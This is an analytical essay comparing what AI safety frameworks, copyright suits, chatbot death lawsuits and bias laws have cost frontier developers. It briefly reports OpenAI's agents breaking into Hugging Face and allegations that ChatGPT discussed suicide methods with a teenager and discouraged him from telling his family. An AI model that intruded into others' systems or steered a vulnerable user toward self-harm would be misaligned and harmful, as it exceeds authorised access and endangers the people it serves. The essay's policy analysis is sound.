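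The same document shows that requiring developers to cover a subject may achieve little. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the EU's code requires it to cover a similar subject, harmful manipulation. OpenAI's compliance document has a section on this, but OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and has not set risk tiers for it, though it has for the other three subjects.

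The compliance documents are binding, and the voluntary ones may be too. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the RSP and the Preparedness Framework both fit that description. OpenAI writes that its compliance document and the Preparedness Framework "together describe OpenAI's practices", and it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs releases, so the Attorney General could argue that OpenAI must comply with both. A company that falsely claimed to follow its voluntary policy might also break the rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk. No court is publicly known to have considered either argument.

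Companies may separate the documents so that their more demanding promises are not legally enforceable. One defence of this is that companies would publish fewer ambitious goals if they could be fined for missing them. I doubt that a large developer would write two documents to avoid a $1 million fine, but it might do so to avoid the EU's fines.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first known dispute over SB 53 came five weeks after it took effect, when OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity. To limit misuse, the company trained it to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitors to send high-risk traffic to an older model with weaker cyber abilities, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*.

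In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the model without safeguards against misalignment. The dispute was about whether OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires these safeguards for every model rated High in cybersecurity or only for those that also have long-range autonomy. It centred on this framework because OpenAI had not yet published its separate compliance document.

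OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities. It had tried to clarify this in the safety report it published with the model. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown long-range autonomy in its tests. Its Safety Advisory Group and other internal experts confirmed this finding. But OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on tests it believed could stand in for one.

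The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already had the world's top scores on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI couldn't be sure that the new model lacked this ability. It added that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before releasing the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

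I think the complaint's strongest objection is to the timing. If a company can narrow an ambiguous rule in a report published on launch day, it gets much of the benefit of a revision without having to call it one. The claim that the model was too autonomous is a weaker legal argument, because OpenAI's framework leaves that judgement to OpenAI.

OpenAI could not defend itself just by showing that it had read its framework in good faith. SB 53 has an exception for false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but not for failing to follow a framework. An honest mistake might still reduce the penalty, which depends on how serious the violation was.

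The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty or ruling had become public by December. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company may choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it.

Critics raised a similar question in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), Calvin said the model involved seemed to meet the definition of Critical and asked whether OpenAI disputed this.

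### The fines compared with revenue

The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest companies its framework duties cover, those with revenue just over $500 million. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, a round figure chosen for illustration, it is 0.002%, or about ten and a half minutes of revenue. In the earlier numerical example, a short delay cost a developer $200 million and a long halt cost $2 billion. A developer that considered only the fine for one violation would break its promise in both cases, because the fine is smaller than either cost.

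How courts count violations could matter more than the maximum fine for each one. If a company sold a model without required safeguards for 60 days and a court counted each day separately, the maximum would be $60 million in California and $178 million in New York, which is close to the cost of the short delay. Neither state's law specifies how to count violations, but New York's sets a daily fine of $1,000 for failing to file a registration statement, which suggests its legislators didn't intend daily counting for the other violations.

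The EU's maximum fine is large enough to influence the decision. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, which is more than the short delay costs but less than the long halt. But a company will discount that figure by the chance of paying it. If it expected a 10% chance of the maximum fine, the expected cost would be $150 million, less than the cost of even the short delay.

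State laws may raise the cost of breaking a framework more by exposing breaches than by fining companies. A company can lose staff and customers when a breach becomes public, and the law does not cap those losses as it does fines. SB 53 forbids companies to retaliate against safety staff who report a violation to the Attorney General, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that these employees can sue over retaliation.

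## What copyright and product-liability claims have cost

Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers for downloading pirated books, while no developer is publicly known to have paid a fine for breaking its safety framework. Only the Attorney General can seek a fine under California's SB 53, but anyone who owns a registered copyright can sue an AI company, and the potential damages increase with each work involved. Families can also sue if they believe a chatbot contributed to a death.

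Besides paying damages, developers facing these claims pay lawyers, buy licences and redesign products, and they risk a court order to stop using a model. Outsiders can estimate only a small part of these costs.

### How copyright damages multiply

A copyright owner in the US can seek either its actual losses plus the infringer's profits, or statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. The Copyright Act normally sets statutory damages at $750 to $30,000 per work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, meaning roughly that the infringer knew it was breaking the law or didn't care. Ten illegal copies of one novel lead to a single award, because damages are set per work rather than per copy. To qualify for statutory damages, the owner must generally have registered the work before the infringement began.

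These amounts are manageable in a dispute over one photograph or a few songs, but AI developers copy millions of books. If a developer infringed the copyrights in a million registered books, a jury would normally have to award at least $750 million, even if it thought each book had lost only a few cents in sales.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024, claiming it had used pirated copies of their books to train Claude. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was lawful. But he found that Anthropic had infringed copyright by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library", according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. In July, he allowed the authors to sue on behalf of nearly every US author whose pirated books were involved. A trial to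 decide how much Anthropic owed was due to start in December.

Press reports put the potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. That estimate was reasonable in July 2025, when Anthropic's own lawyers expected the number of books to be "in the millions". The settlement covered far fewer, just over 482,000 according to the Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). The table applies the statutory amounts to that figure.

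| Amount per work | Total for 482,000 works |
|---|---|
| $750, the usual minimum | $0.36 billion |
| About $3,100, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the maximum without wilfulness | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $72.3 billion |

Anthropic paid about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. Some authors objected that this was too little, but Araceli Martínez-Olguín, the judge who approved the deal, thought they were unrealistic about the risks of a trial.

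The cost of delaying payment during an appeal also gave Anthropic a reason to settle, whatever it expected the appeals court to decide. Obsolete's *Anthropic Faces Potentially “Business-Ending” Copyright Lawsuit* explained that a company that loses at trial must usually post a bond for the full award to delay payment while it appeals. Such bonds typically require collateral worth the whole sum and cost another 1–2% a year. For an award of $14.5 billion, the annual premium would have been $145 million to $290 million. Anthropic had raised about $17.2 billion in total by then, much of it as credit for cloud computing. Judges often cut enormous awards, sometimes by orders of magnitude, but if the trial judge had let a large award stand, Anthropic would have needed the collateral to delay payment during an appeal.

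Judge Martínez-Olguín gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement on 20 July 2026. Rights holders had by then claimed about 91% of the books. They will receive less than the full $3,100 per work because legal fees and costs come out of the settlement fund, as TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) notes. The judge awarded the authors' lawyers $101.6 million, or about $210 per work, after they had asked for $187.5 million. These fees don't add to what Anthropic pays. Anthropic also has to pay its own lawyers, but that amount isn't public.

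Anthropic is paying the settlement in instalments. It paid $300 million in 2025 and still owed $1.2 billion at the end of June 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, citing a report from the authors' lawyers, lists a payment of $450 million on 19 August and another due by September 2027.

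The delay gave Anthropic's sales time to grow, so a $1.5 billion settlement that could have crippled the company in 2024 became affordable before most of it fell due. The settlement was about a third of Anthropic's 2025 sales of $4.6 billion. In the second quarter of 2026 the company had sales of $11.6 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*, or $1.5 billion about every twelve days.

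Anthropic also has to destroy the pirated files, but the reported terms don't require it to withdraw or retrain any model. It had already bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, which Alsup also considered fair use. If buying and scanning a book cost $20 (an invented figure), replacing all 7 million pirated copies this way would have cost $140 million, less than a tenth of the settlement.

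### The copyright claims still open

About 350 authors left the Bartz settlement in the hope of winning more on their own (Los Angeles Times, *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors*, 2026). If each had one eligible work and won the maximum, Anthropic would owe them about $52 million. The total could be higher, because some authors will have several works and some opt-out suits also accuse Anthropic of removing copyright notices, which can bring separate damages. The opt-outs will probably still cost Anthropic less than the settlement.

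The music publishers' claim is nominally larger. In January 2026, Universal, Concord and ABKCO filed a second suit against Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs, and Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO* put the potential statutory damages at more than $3 billion. That figure is 20,000 songs multiplied by the maximum of $150,000 per work. The same songs would bring $15 million at the minimum of $750, and about $62 million at the rate per work in Bartz. Headline figures in copyright suits are poor forecasts because they usually depend on the plaintiff winning on every work and the jury awarding the maximum each time.

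Anthropic also faces four copyright actions in Canada, including claims from authors and from the Quebec newspaper publisher La Presse. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 over its use of Reddit's data, but in September 2026 a court narrowed that case to breach of contract, interference with contract and unfair competition. Statutory copyright damages don't apply to those claims, so any damages won't be multiplied in the same way by the number of posts Anthropic copied.

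### Licences, redesign and the risk of an injunction

Other developers have paid for content in advance. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's licence with News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for using OpenAI's technology. It later reported that Amazon's licence with The New York Times was worth $20 million to $25 million a year. HarperCollins offered its authors a three-year deal for selected books at $5,000 per title, split equally between author and publisher. That is more than Anthropic paid per work in Bartz, but it bought permission for future training, whereas Anthropic's payment settled claims over past copying.

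Only part of this spending is a cost of copyright law. A news licence also lets a chatbot display and link to new articles, and a developer might pay for that even if training on old articles were free. Most licences are private, and the reported figures come from unnamed sources or from publishers with a reason to advertise a high price.

The music companies obtained changes to products as well as money. In October 2025, Universal Music settled with Udio, a start-up whose AI generates songs, for an undisclosed sum. Udio stopped letting users download their songs and agreed to launch a licensed service that would keep songs on its platform. A month later, Warner Music settled with Suno, Udio's main rival. Suno agreed to replace its existing models with licensed ones and to restrict downloads. Losing a feature that customers pay for may hurt a small company more than paying damages.

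A court can also impose such changes. US copyright law allows judges to forbid further infringement and order the destruction of infringing copies, and The New York Times asked in its 2023 suit against OpenAI and Microsoft for the destruction of models trained on its articles. No US court is publicly known to have ordered a frontier developer to destroy a model on these grounds. The possibility of an injunction matters in negotiations because it can stop sales. If a court had stopped all of Anthropic's sales in the second quarter of 2026, the company would have lost as much revenue in twelve days as it agreed to pay in Bartz. A judge would more likely stop only the use of particular data or models, and Alsup's ruling that training was lawful made even that less likely for Anthropic.

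### Deaths linked to chatbots

Unlike copyright law, product-liability law does not set statutory damages. A family that sues over a death has to persuade a jury that a defective product contributed to it. The jury then decides how much to award for the loss and may add punitive damages. The number of claims grows with the number of people harmed, and each family has to prove its own case.

Megan Garcia brought the first prominent case in October 2024. Her son Sewell Setzer, who was 14, had killed himself that February after months of intense conversations with a character on Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with AI personas. She sued its owner, Character Technologies, the company's two founders, and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the company's technology. She alleged that the app was a defective product that drew children into sexualised and emotionally dependent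 relationships without adequate warnings or protection.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. Character had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but she was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage. She also allowed the product-liability claims so far as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The ruling didn't decide whether the app had caused the death of Garcia's son.

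In January 2026, Garcia, Character and Google told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury will decide the case. Families in Colorado, New York and Texas settled similar cases at the same time. None of the parties disclosed a sum.

Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, and it began checking users' ages. The ban meant giving up some users, though fewer than a tenth of all users had reported being under 18.

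Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help him write a note. They also accused OpenAI of rushing the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he used. OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

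The Raines asked for damages and for a court order requiring age verification, parental controls and regular independent audits. At the start of 2026 their case was still pending, and no court had decided whether OpenAI was liable. But OpenAI had already made some of the changes. It introduced parental controls on 29 September 2025, five weeks after the Raines sued, and in January 2026 it began using software to estimate which users were under 18 and limit what ChatGPT would discuss with them. Adults whom the software wrongly identifies as minors can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

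If such a system misclassified 2% of 100 million adults as minors, two million customers would have to prove their age or accept a more limited product, and some would leave. Neither OpenAI nor Character has published what its age checks cost or how much revenue it lost because of them.

The lawsuits were not the only reason for the changes. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and the next month California passed a law requiring their operators to protect minors and respond to signs of suicidal thinking. OpenAI presumably also wanted to reassure parents.

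OpenAI's framework had little to do with the Raines' claims, because it had no threshold for harm to a vulnerable user. The Raines relied on ordinary product-liability law, which applied to OpenAI whether or not it had made any safety commitments.

### Why the known sums are a skewed sample

Bartz was an unusual copyright claim. Judge Alsup had already ruled against Anthropic on the pirated library, the authors could sue as a class, and the defendant had raised billions of dollars from investors. Few plaintiffs have all three advantages. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another federal judge in San Francisco sided with Meta against thirteen authors who had challenged its use of their books for training.

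Published settlements tend to leave out weak claims, which courts dismiss or the parties settle quietly for a small amount. Lawyers who are paid out of the winnings also prefer to sue companies that can afford a large award, so many of the suits target the biggest developers. An average of the published settlements would therefore overstate what a typical claim costs a typical AI company. Some large payments may be missing too, since the amount of the Garcia settlement is not public and could be small or large.

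The published sums also leave out companies that litigation ruins before anyone wins damages. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that built a legal research tool, blamed the cost of defending a copyright suit from Thomson Reuters when it closed in early 2021. Thomson Reuters did not win its important ruling on fair use until four years later.

This bias matters less when estimating the total that the largest developers have paid, because a few very large payments make up most of it, and payments that large are the most likely to become public.

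### What Anthropic told investors

The filing for Anthropic's November 2026 stock-market listing is one of the few documents in which the two kinds of cost can be compared. A company that sells shares to the public must describe the risks to its business. In Anthropic's filing, 93 of the 335 pages are about risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

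Anthropic gives a precise figure for Bartz but no estimate for its unresolved cases, in which it says it will defend itself "vigorously". This follows from accounting rules, under which a company records a loss from a lawsuit once the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. The Bartz settlement met that test. The lack of an estimate for the music and Canadian cases doesn't mean that Anthropic expects to pay nothing. *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes the company's warning that courts have not yet authoritatively settled how copyright law applies to training.

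Anthropic describes the cost of safety in much less measurable terms. Besides disclosing the training delay in its prospectus, it tells investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and that its rivals may not adopt similar measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Anthropic also says its public positions on safety and regulation could bring "political backlash". Reports on the filing give no dollar figure for the cost of its safety policy.

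The missing figure is weak evidence about the size of the cost. A company records a settlement in its accounts as a debt. It doesn't record the revenue it lost by releasing a model late, and it includes the salaries of security staff in larger categories. If Anthropic had lost $1.5 billion in sales by holding back Mythos, its accounts would show lower revenue but not the reason. Financial statements therefore make lawsuits look expensive relative to restraint.

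Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeal panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic warns that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers may delay purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company evidently accepted a commercial risk over a principle, but that principle comes from its rules on how customers may use Claude, and no capability threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy required the refusal.

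Anthropic has warned investors that it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes the company as describing risks to children as potentially "particularly acute" and saying it might discover a dangerous ability only after release and have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". Part of the spending on safeguards can therefore be seen as protection against future claims like those of the Garcia and Raine families.

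These warnings deserve less weight than the recorded debt to the authors. Companies going public commonly list every risk their lawyers can think of, as the finance professor Jay Ritter pointed out to CBS News, because a warning protects them if investors later sue. Mowshowitz, however, thinks Anthropic used the prospectus to play down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wanted to look like a normal company.

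Anthropic tells investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than any single insurer, or possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. The company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. A catastrophe of the kind that the frameworks describe could do $300 billion in damage. Anthropic might otherwise sell shares to pay the victims, but the share price would probably collapse at the same time. Copyright owners could make Anthropic pay for the books because it could survive the bill, but victims who sued after a large enough disaster could not recover more than the company had left.

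## Bias rules, and the costs compared

Bias rules don't fit the pattern the copyright settlement suggests, that legal duties cost more than voluntary promises. Legislators have passed laws against discrimination by automated systems in hiring, lending and similar decisions, but they have replaced or postponed some of the strictest, and officials have rarely enforced the best-known one. Most of the duties fall on firms that use the systems, and there is no public record of a frontier developer paying a penalty under these laws.

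### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its first framework. It covers software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer that uses such software must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the audit results and tell applicants about the software.

The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each race and sex. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio for women is their rate, 0.4, divided by the men's rate, 0.5, which is 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.3 can comply by publishing the figure.

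Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, which is more than half the maximum fine for one violation of California's frontier AI law. For that study, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. A year later, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports in total, and audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

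Each employer decides whether the law covers its software, so the missing reports don't prove that hundreds of employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule a human, so two employers could use the same software and have different duties. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The discretion clauses in frameworks cause the same difficulty, since outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has broken a rule or decided that the rule doesn't apply.

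An employer may also be safer if it doesn't publish its audit. A low impact ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination suit, and the damages could be much larger than the city's fines. Auditors said in interviews that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 ratios that the students found were below 0.8, as one would expect if employers with bad results didn't publish them.

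In June 2025, Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga, whose agency enforces New York City's AI hiring law, told the city council that her staff were not experts in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the job, and would continue with an "education-first approach" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). That December, the state comptroller called the agency's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that three-quarters of the state auditors' test calls about hiring tools never reached the agency. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies.

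All 32 companies had published audits, so the agency was checking employers that had at least tried to comply. If an employer put its chance of a fine at one in 32 and assumed the maximum fine for a full year, its expected fine would be about $17,000. An employer that published nothing might have expected less. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations but declined to create a process for finding violations other than through complaints.

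This could change without a new law. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the agency that enforces Local Law 144 has a new commissioner, a larger budget and a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. In September 2026 the agency reached a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash, though that case concerned delivery workers' pay rather than biased software.

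Even a weakly enforced law can cost a software vendor sales. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some New York employers stopped using automated hiring tools because of Local Law 144. Nobody has published an estimate of the lost business.

### Colorado's replacement and the EU's delay

Colorado tried to put more of the burden on developers. Its 2024 AI Act required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked the legislature to revisit it. Legislators could agree only to delay the start date from February to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). On 14 May 2026, 47 days before the new date, Polis signed a replacement, so the 2024 act never took effect.

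Colorado's replacement AI law applies from January 2027. It drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps disclosure and record-keeping duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It also limits developers' liability to uses they intended, marketed or agreed to by contract, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains. A company that sells a general-purpose model would probably not be liable if a customer turned it into a hiring tool against the terms of sale.

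Enforcement may start later than January. The AI developer xAI sued over the original act, and LawFuel reported that a court had suspended enforcement of both versions until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

Like developers that loosened a framework shortly before reaching a threshold, Colorado's legislators removed the most demanding duty before it could cost anyone much. A developer can revise its framework by itself, but opponents of Colorado's law needed a majority in the legislature and the governor's signature.

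The EU has postponed its rules too. The AI Act classes systems used for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring as high-risk. A developer that sells one must manage its risks, check its training data for bias, document how it works and assess it before sale. The firm that uses it must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign people to oversee it. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

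The European Commission estimated the cost of the high-risk duties when it proposed the act in 2021. For a typical system worth €170,000, the supplier would pay €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or about 5% to 9% of the system's value in total. The user would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

The Commission's consultants broke the requirements into tasks, estimated the hours for each and multiplied them by an hourly wage. They calculated that a company that did none of the work already would pay about €29,000 per system, or 17% of the system's value. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the 17% figure to project a cost of €31 billion over five years. Members of the consulting team replied that the think tank had applied a worst case for high-risk systems to AI spending in general. Much of the dispute was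 about what companies would have done without the law, and the same question is the main difficulty in estimating the cost of a safety framework.

All these figures are forecasts from before the act passed. Companies have not yet had to comply with the high-risk duties, so nobody can compare the estimates with actual spending.

### Developers and the firms that use their systems

| Rule | Duties on the developer or vendor | Duties on the firm using the system |
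|---|---|---|
| New York City, since July 2023 | None directly | Annual audit, published summary, notice to applicants |
| Illinois civil-rights amendments, since January 2026 | None directly | No discriminatory effect from AI in employment; notice to employees |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Disclosure and record-keeping | Disclosure, record-keeping and respect for consumers' new rights |
| EU high-risk duties, from December 2027 | Risk management, data checks, documentation, assessment before sale | Human oversight, monitoring, use as instructed |

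New York regulated employers partly because a city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. Employers are therefore responsible for audits of tools they did not build. *Null Compliance* notes that neither employers nor their auditors typically have direct access to the training data.

A lawsuit may shift some of the cost to vendors. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software, in February 2023. He says employers using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed him to argue that Workday acted as the employers' "agent", according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*. The following year she let the age claims proceed on behalf of other applicants. Workday had told the court that its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue, so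 even small damages per person could total a very large sum.

On 22 June 2026, Lin refused to dismiss most of the amended suit (Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit*, 2026). She also allowed applicants from other states to rely on California law, because they allege that Workday designed and ran the screening tools from its headquarters there (Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*). Workday calls the claims false and says its customers control their own hiring. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

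The argument about location could matter to Anthropic and OpenAI, which are also based in California. The argument about agency would be harder to use against them. Workday's software allegedly ranked and rejected applicants for employers, while a company that supplies a general-purpose model to a recruitment firm is one step further from the decision.

Some firms that do not train frontier models have paid to settle bias claims. SafeRent, which built software that scores prospective tenants, agreed to pay about $2.3 million in 2024. The student lender Earnest paid Massachusetts $2.5 million in 2025 over allegations that included using a biased model to make loans.

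### The four kinds of duty side by side

The table compares the largest documented costs. For frameworks, it leaves out delays that no written promise required, including Anthropic's decisions to hold back Mythos and postpone its next training run.

| | Frameworks | Copyright | Product liability | Bias rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the duty | The developer | Congress and the courts | Mostly state courts and legislatures | City, state, federal and EU lawmakers |
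| What triggers it | A model that reaches a threshold, or may have | Copying protected works without permission | A defective product that contributes to an injury | Selling or using a system for decisions such as hiring |
| When the first cost fell | Testing and preparation from 2023; ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 | Lawsuits from 2023; Anthropic's first settlement payment in 2025 | First prominent chatbot lawsuit and product changes in late 2024 | July 2023 for New York employers; none known for frontier developers |
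| Largest documented cost | No dollar figure; Anthropic's first filters added about 24% to running costs in research tests | $1.5bn (Anthropic) | Undisclosed settlements (Character and Google) | None known for frontier developers; a few million dollars for other firms |
| Share of the developer's revenue at the time | Unknown | About a third of 2025 sales | Unknown | None known |
| Can the developer change the duty alone? | Yes, though California requires it to publish and justify material changes to its legal framework | No | No | No, though an employer can sometimes use a tool in a way that the law doesn't cover |

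Only the copyright column has a dollar figure for a frontier developer, partly because company accounts show a large settlement but not the cost of restraint.

### Objections to the comparison

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was a cost of breaking a rule, unlike the cost of filters, which comes from complying with one. Anthropic could have obtained the books legally. Buying and scanning the 482,000 books in the settlement would have cost about $10 million at the invented price of $20 each used earlier. A three-year training licence for all of them would have cost $2.4 billion at HarperCollins' rate of $5,000 per title. The trial judge found both the scanning and the training lawful, so buying and scanning the books would probably have been enough, and would have avoided most of the expense of the settlement.

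With safety frameworks, by contrast, developers have paid for safeguards but, as far as anyone knows, not for a breach. A copyright settlement therefore shows that copyright owners can make a breach expensive, but comparing it with the price of safeguards doesn't show which duty is more burdensome to keep. Whether a developer will keep a promise that has become inconvenient depends more on how expensive a breach would be than on how burdensome the duty is.

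Lost time also has to be expressed in dollars to be compared with a settlement. Anthropic's sales averaged about $88 million a week in 2025 and $890 million a week in the second quarter of 2026. A delay costs the company only part of that, because it keeps selling its older models. The next table shows how long a delay would have to last to cost $1.5 billion in sales, depending on the share of sales lost.

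| Share of sales lost during the delay | Delay needed at 2025 sales | Delay needed at mid-2026 sales |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 339 weeks | 34 weeks |
| 20% | 85 weeks | 8 weeks |

Anthropic held back Mythos for about 17 weeks. If releasing it would have raised sales by about 10% from their mid-2026 rate, the delay cost Anthropic as much revenue as the settlement. Amodei's remark that the company probably lost a significant part of its lead makes 10% seem possible, but it isn't a sales figure. The lost revenue also overstates the lost profit, because Anthropic avoided the computing costs of serving extra customers. If those costs had taken half of the extra revenue, the release would have had to raise sales by about 20% for the lost profit to equal the settlement.

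If the cost of a framework excludes what the developer would have spent anyway, the legal columns should exclude it too. The figures for OpenAI's parental controls and the news licences would both fall, since the companies had other reasons to pay for them. The Bartz settlement needs little adjustment, because Anthropic would have been very unlikely to pay the authors without a legal claim against it.

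A strict rule also isn't necessarily expensive just because a legislature passed it, and New York's hiring law is an example. Comparing the maximum fine under one law with the money collected under another will make the first look far more expensive than it is.

The table also combines costs borne by different companies. Anthropic paid the authors, Character and Google settled with the families, OpenAI bore most of the known cost of a Critical rating, and New York employers paid for the bias audits. No single developer faced all these costs, so adding up the columns would not give any one company's total.

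Defenders of the frameworks could add that copyright is an unusually harsh benchmark. Congress set damages per work long before anyone copied millions of books, and few other laws would let damages grow so quickly. Bias rules are in some ways a fairer benchmark because legislators wrote several of them for AI. The frameworks look expensive compared with what frontier developers have paid under bias rules, partly because those rules mostly bind other companies.

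### How the order changed between 2023 and 2026

When Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks, none of the four duties was known to have cost a frontier developer a large sum. A developer had to judge their cost by what it might owe later. The ranks below are therefore judgements about expected cost at the end of 2023 and known or likely cost in December 2026.

| Duty | End of 2023 | December 2026 | What changed |
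|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 1 | 1 for Anthropic, unclear for OpenAI | Anthropic settled for $1.5bn, but its sales grew much faster than the claims |
| Frameworks | 2 | 2 for Anthropic, possibly 1 for OpenAI | Models reached thresholds, and each week of delay became more expensive |
| Bias rules | 3 | 4 | Colorado replaced its act and the EU postponed its high-risk duties |
| Product liability | 4 | 3 | Families sued over deaths, and companies settled and changed their products |

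Copyright was already the largest risk in 2023 for Anthropic, which had downloaded millions of pirated books. Amodei later said the company's revenue was running at about $100 million a year at the end of 2023. At that rate, the usual minimum damages on the books in the settlement, about $360 million, would have equaled more than three years of revenue. The eventual cost of a safety framework was also uncertain, but Anthropic could revise its framework, unlike the Copyright Act.

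Bias rules also looked more threatening at the time. New York's law was new, and the AI Act that EU negotiators agreed on in December 2023 included duties for high-risk systems. Nobody had yet filed a prominent lawsuit over a death linked to a chatbot. Anyone ranking these costs by the laws then expected would probably have put bias above product liability, and would have been wrong about the next three years.

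How these costs rank for OpenAI in 2026 depends on figures it hasn't published. It has made no known copyright payment as large as Anthropic's, but it still faces suits from newspapers and authors. If the limits on Astra's cyber features, which its framework probably required, reduced OpenAI's sales by even a few percent for a year, the framework may well have cost it more than copyright law has so far.

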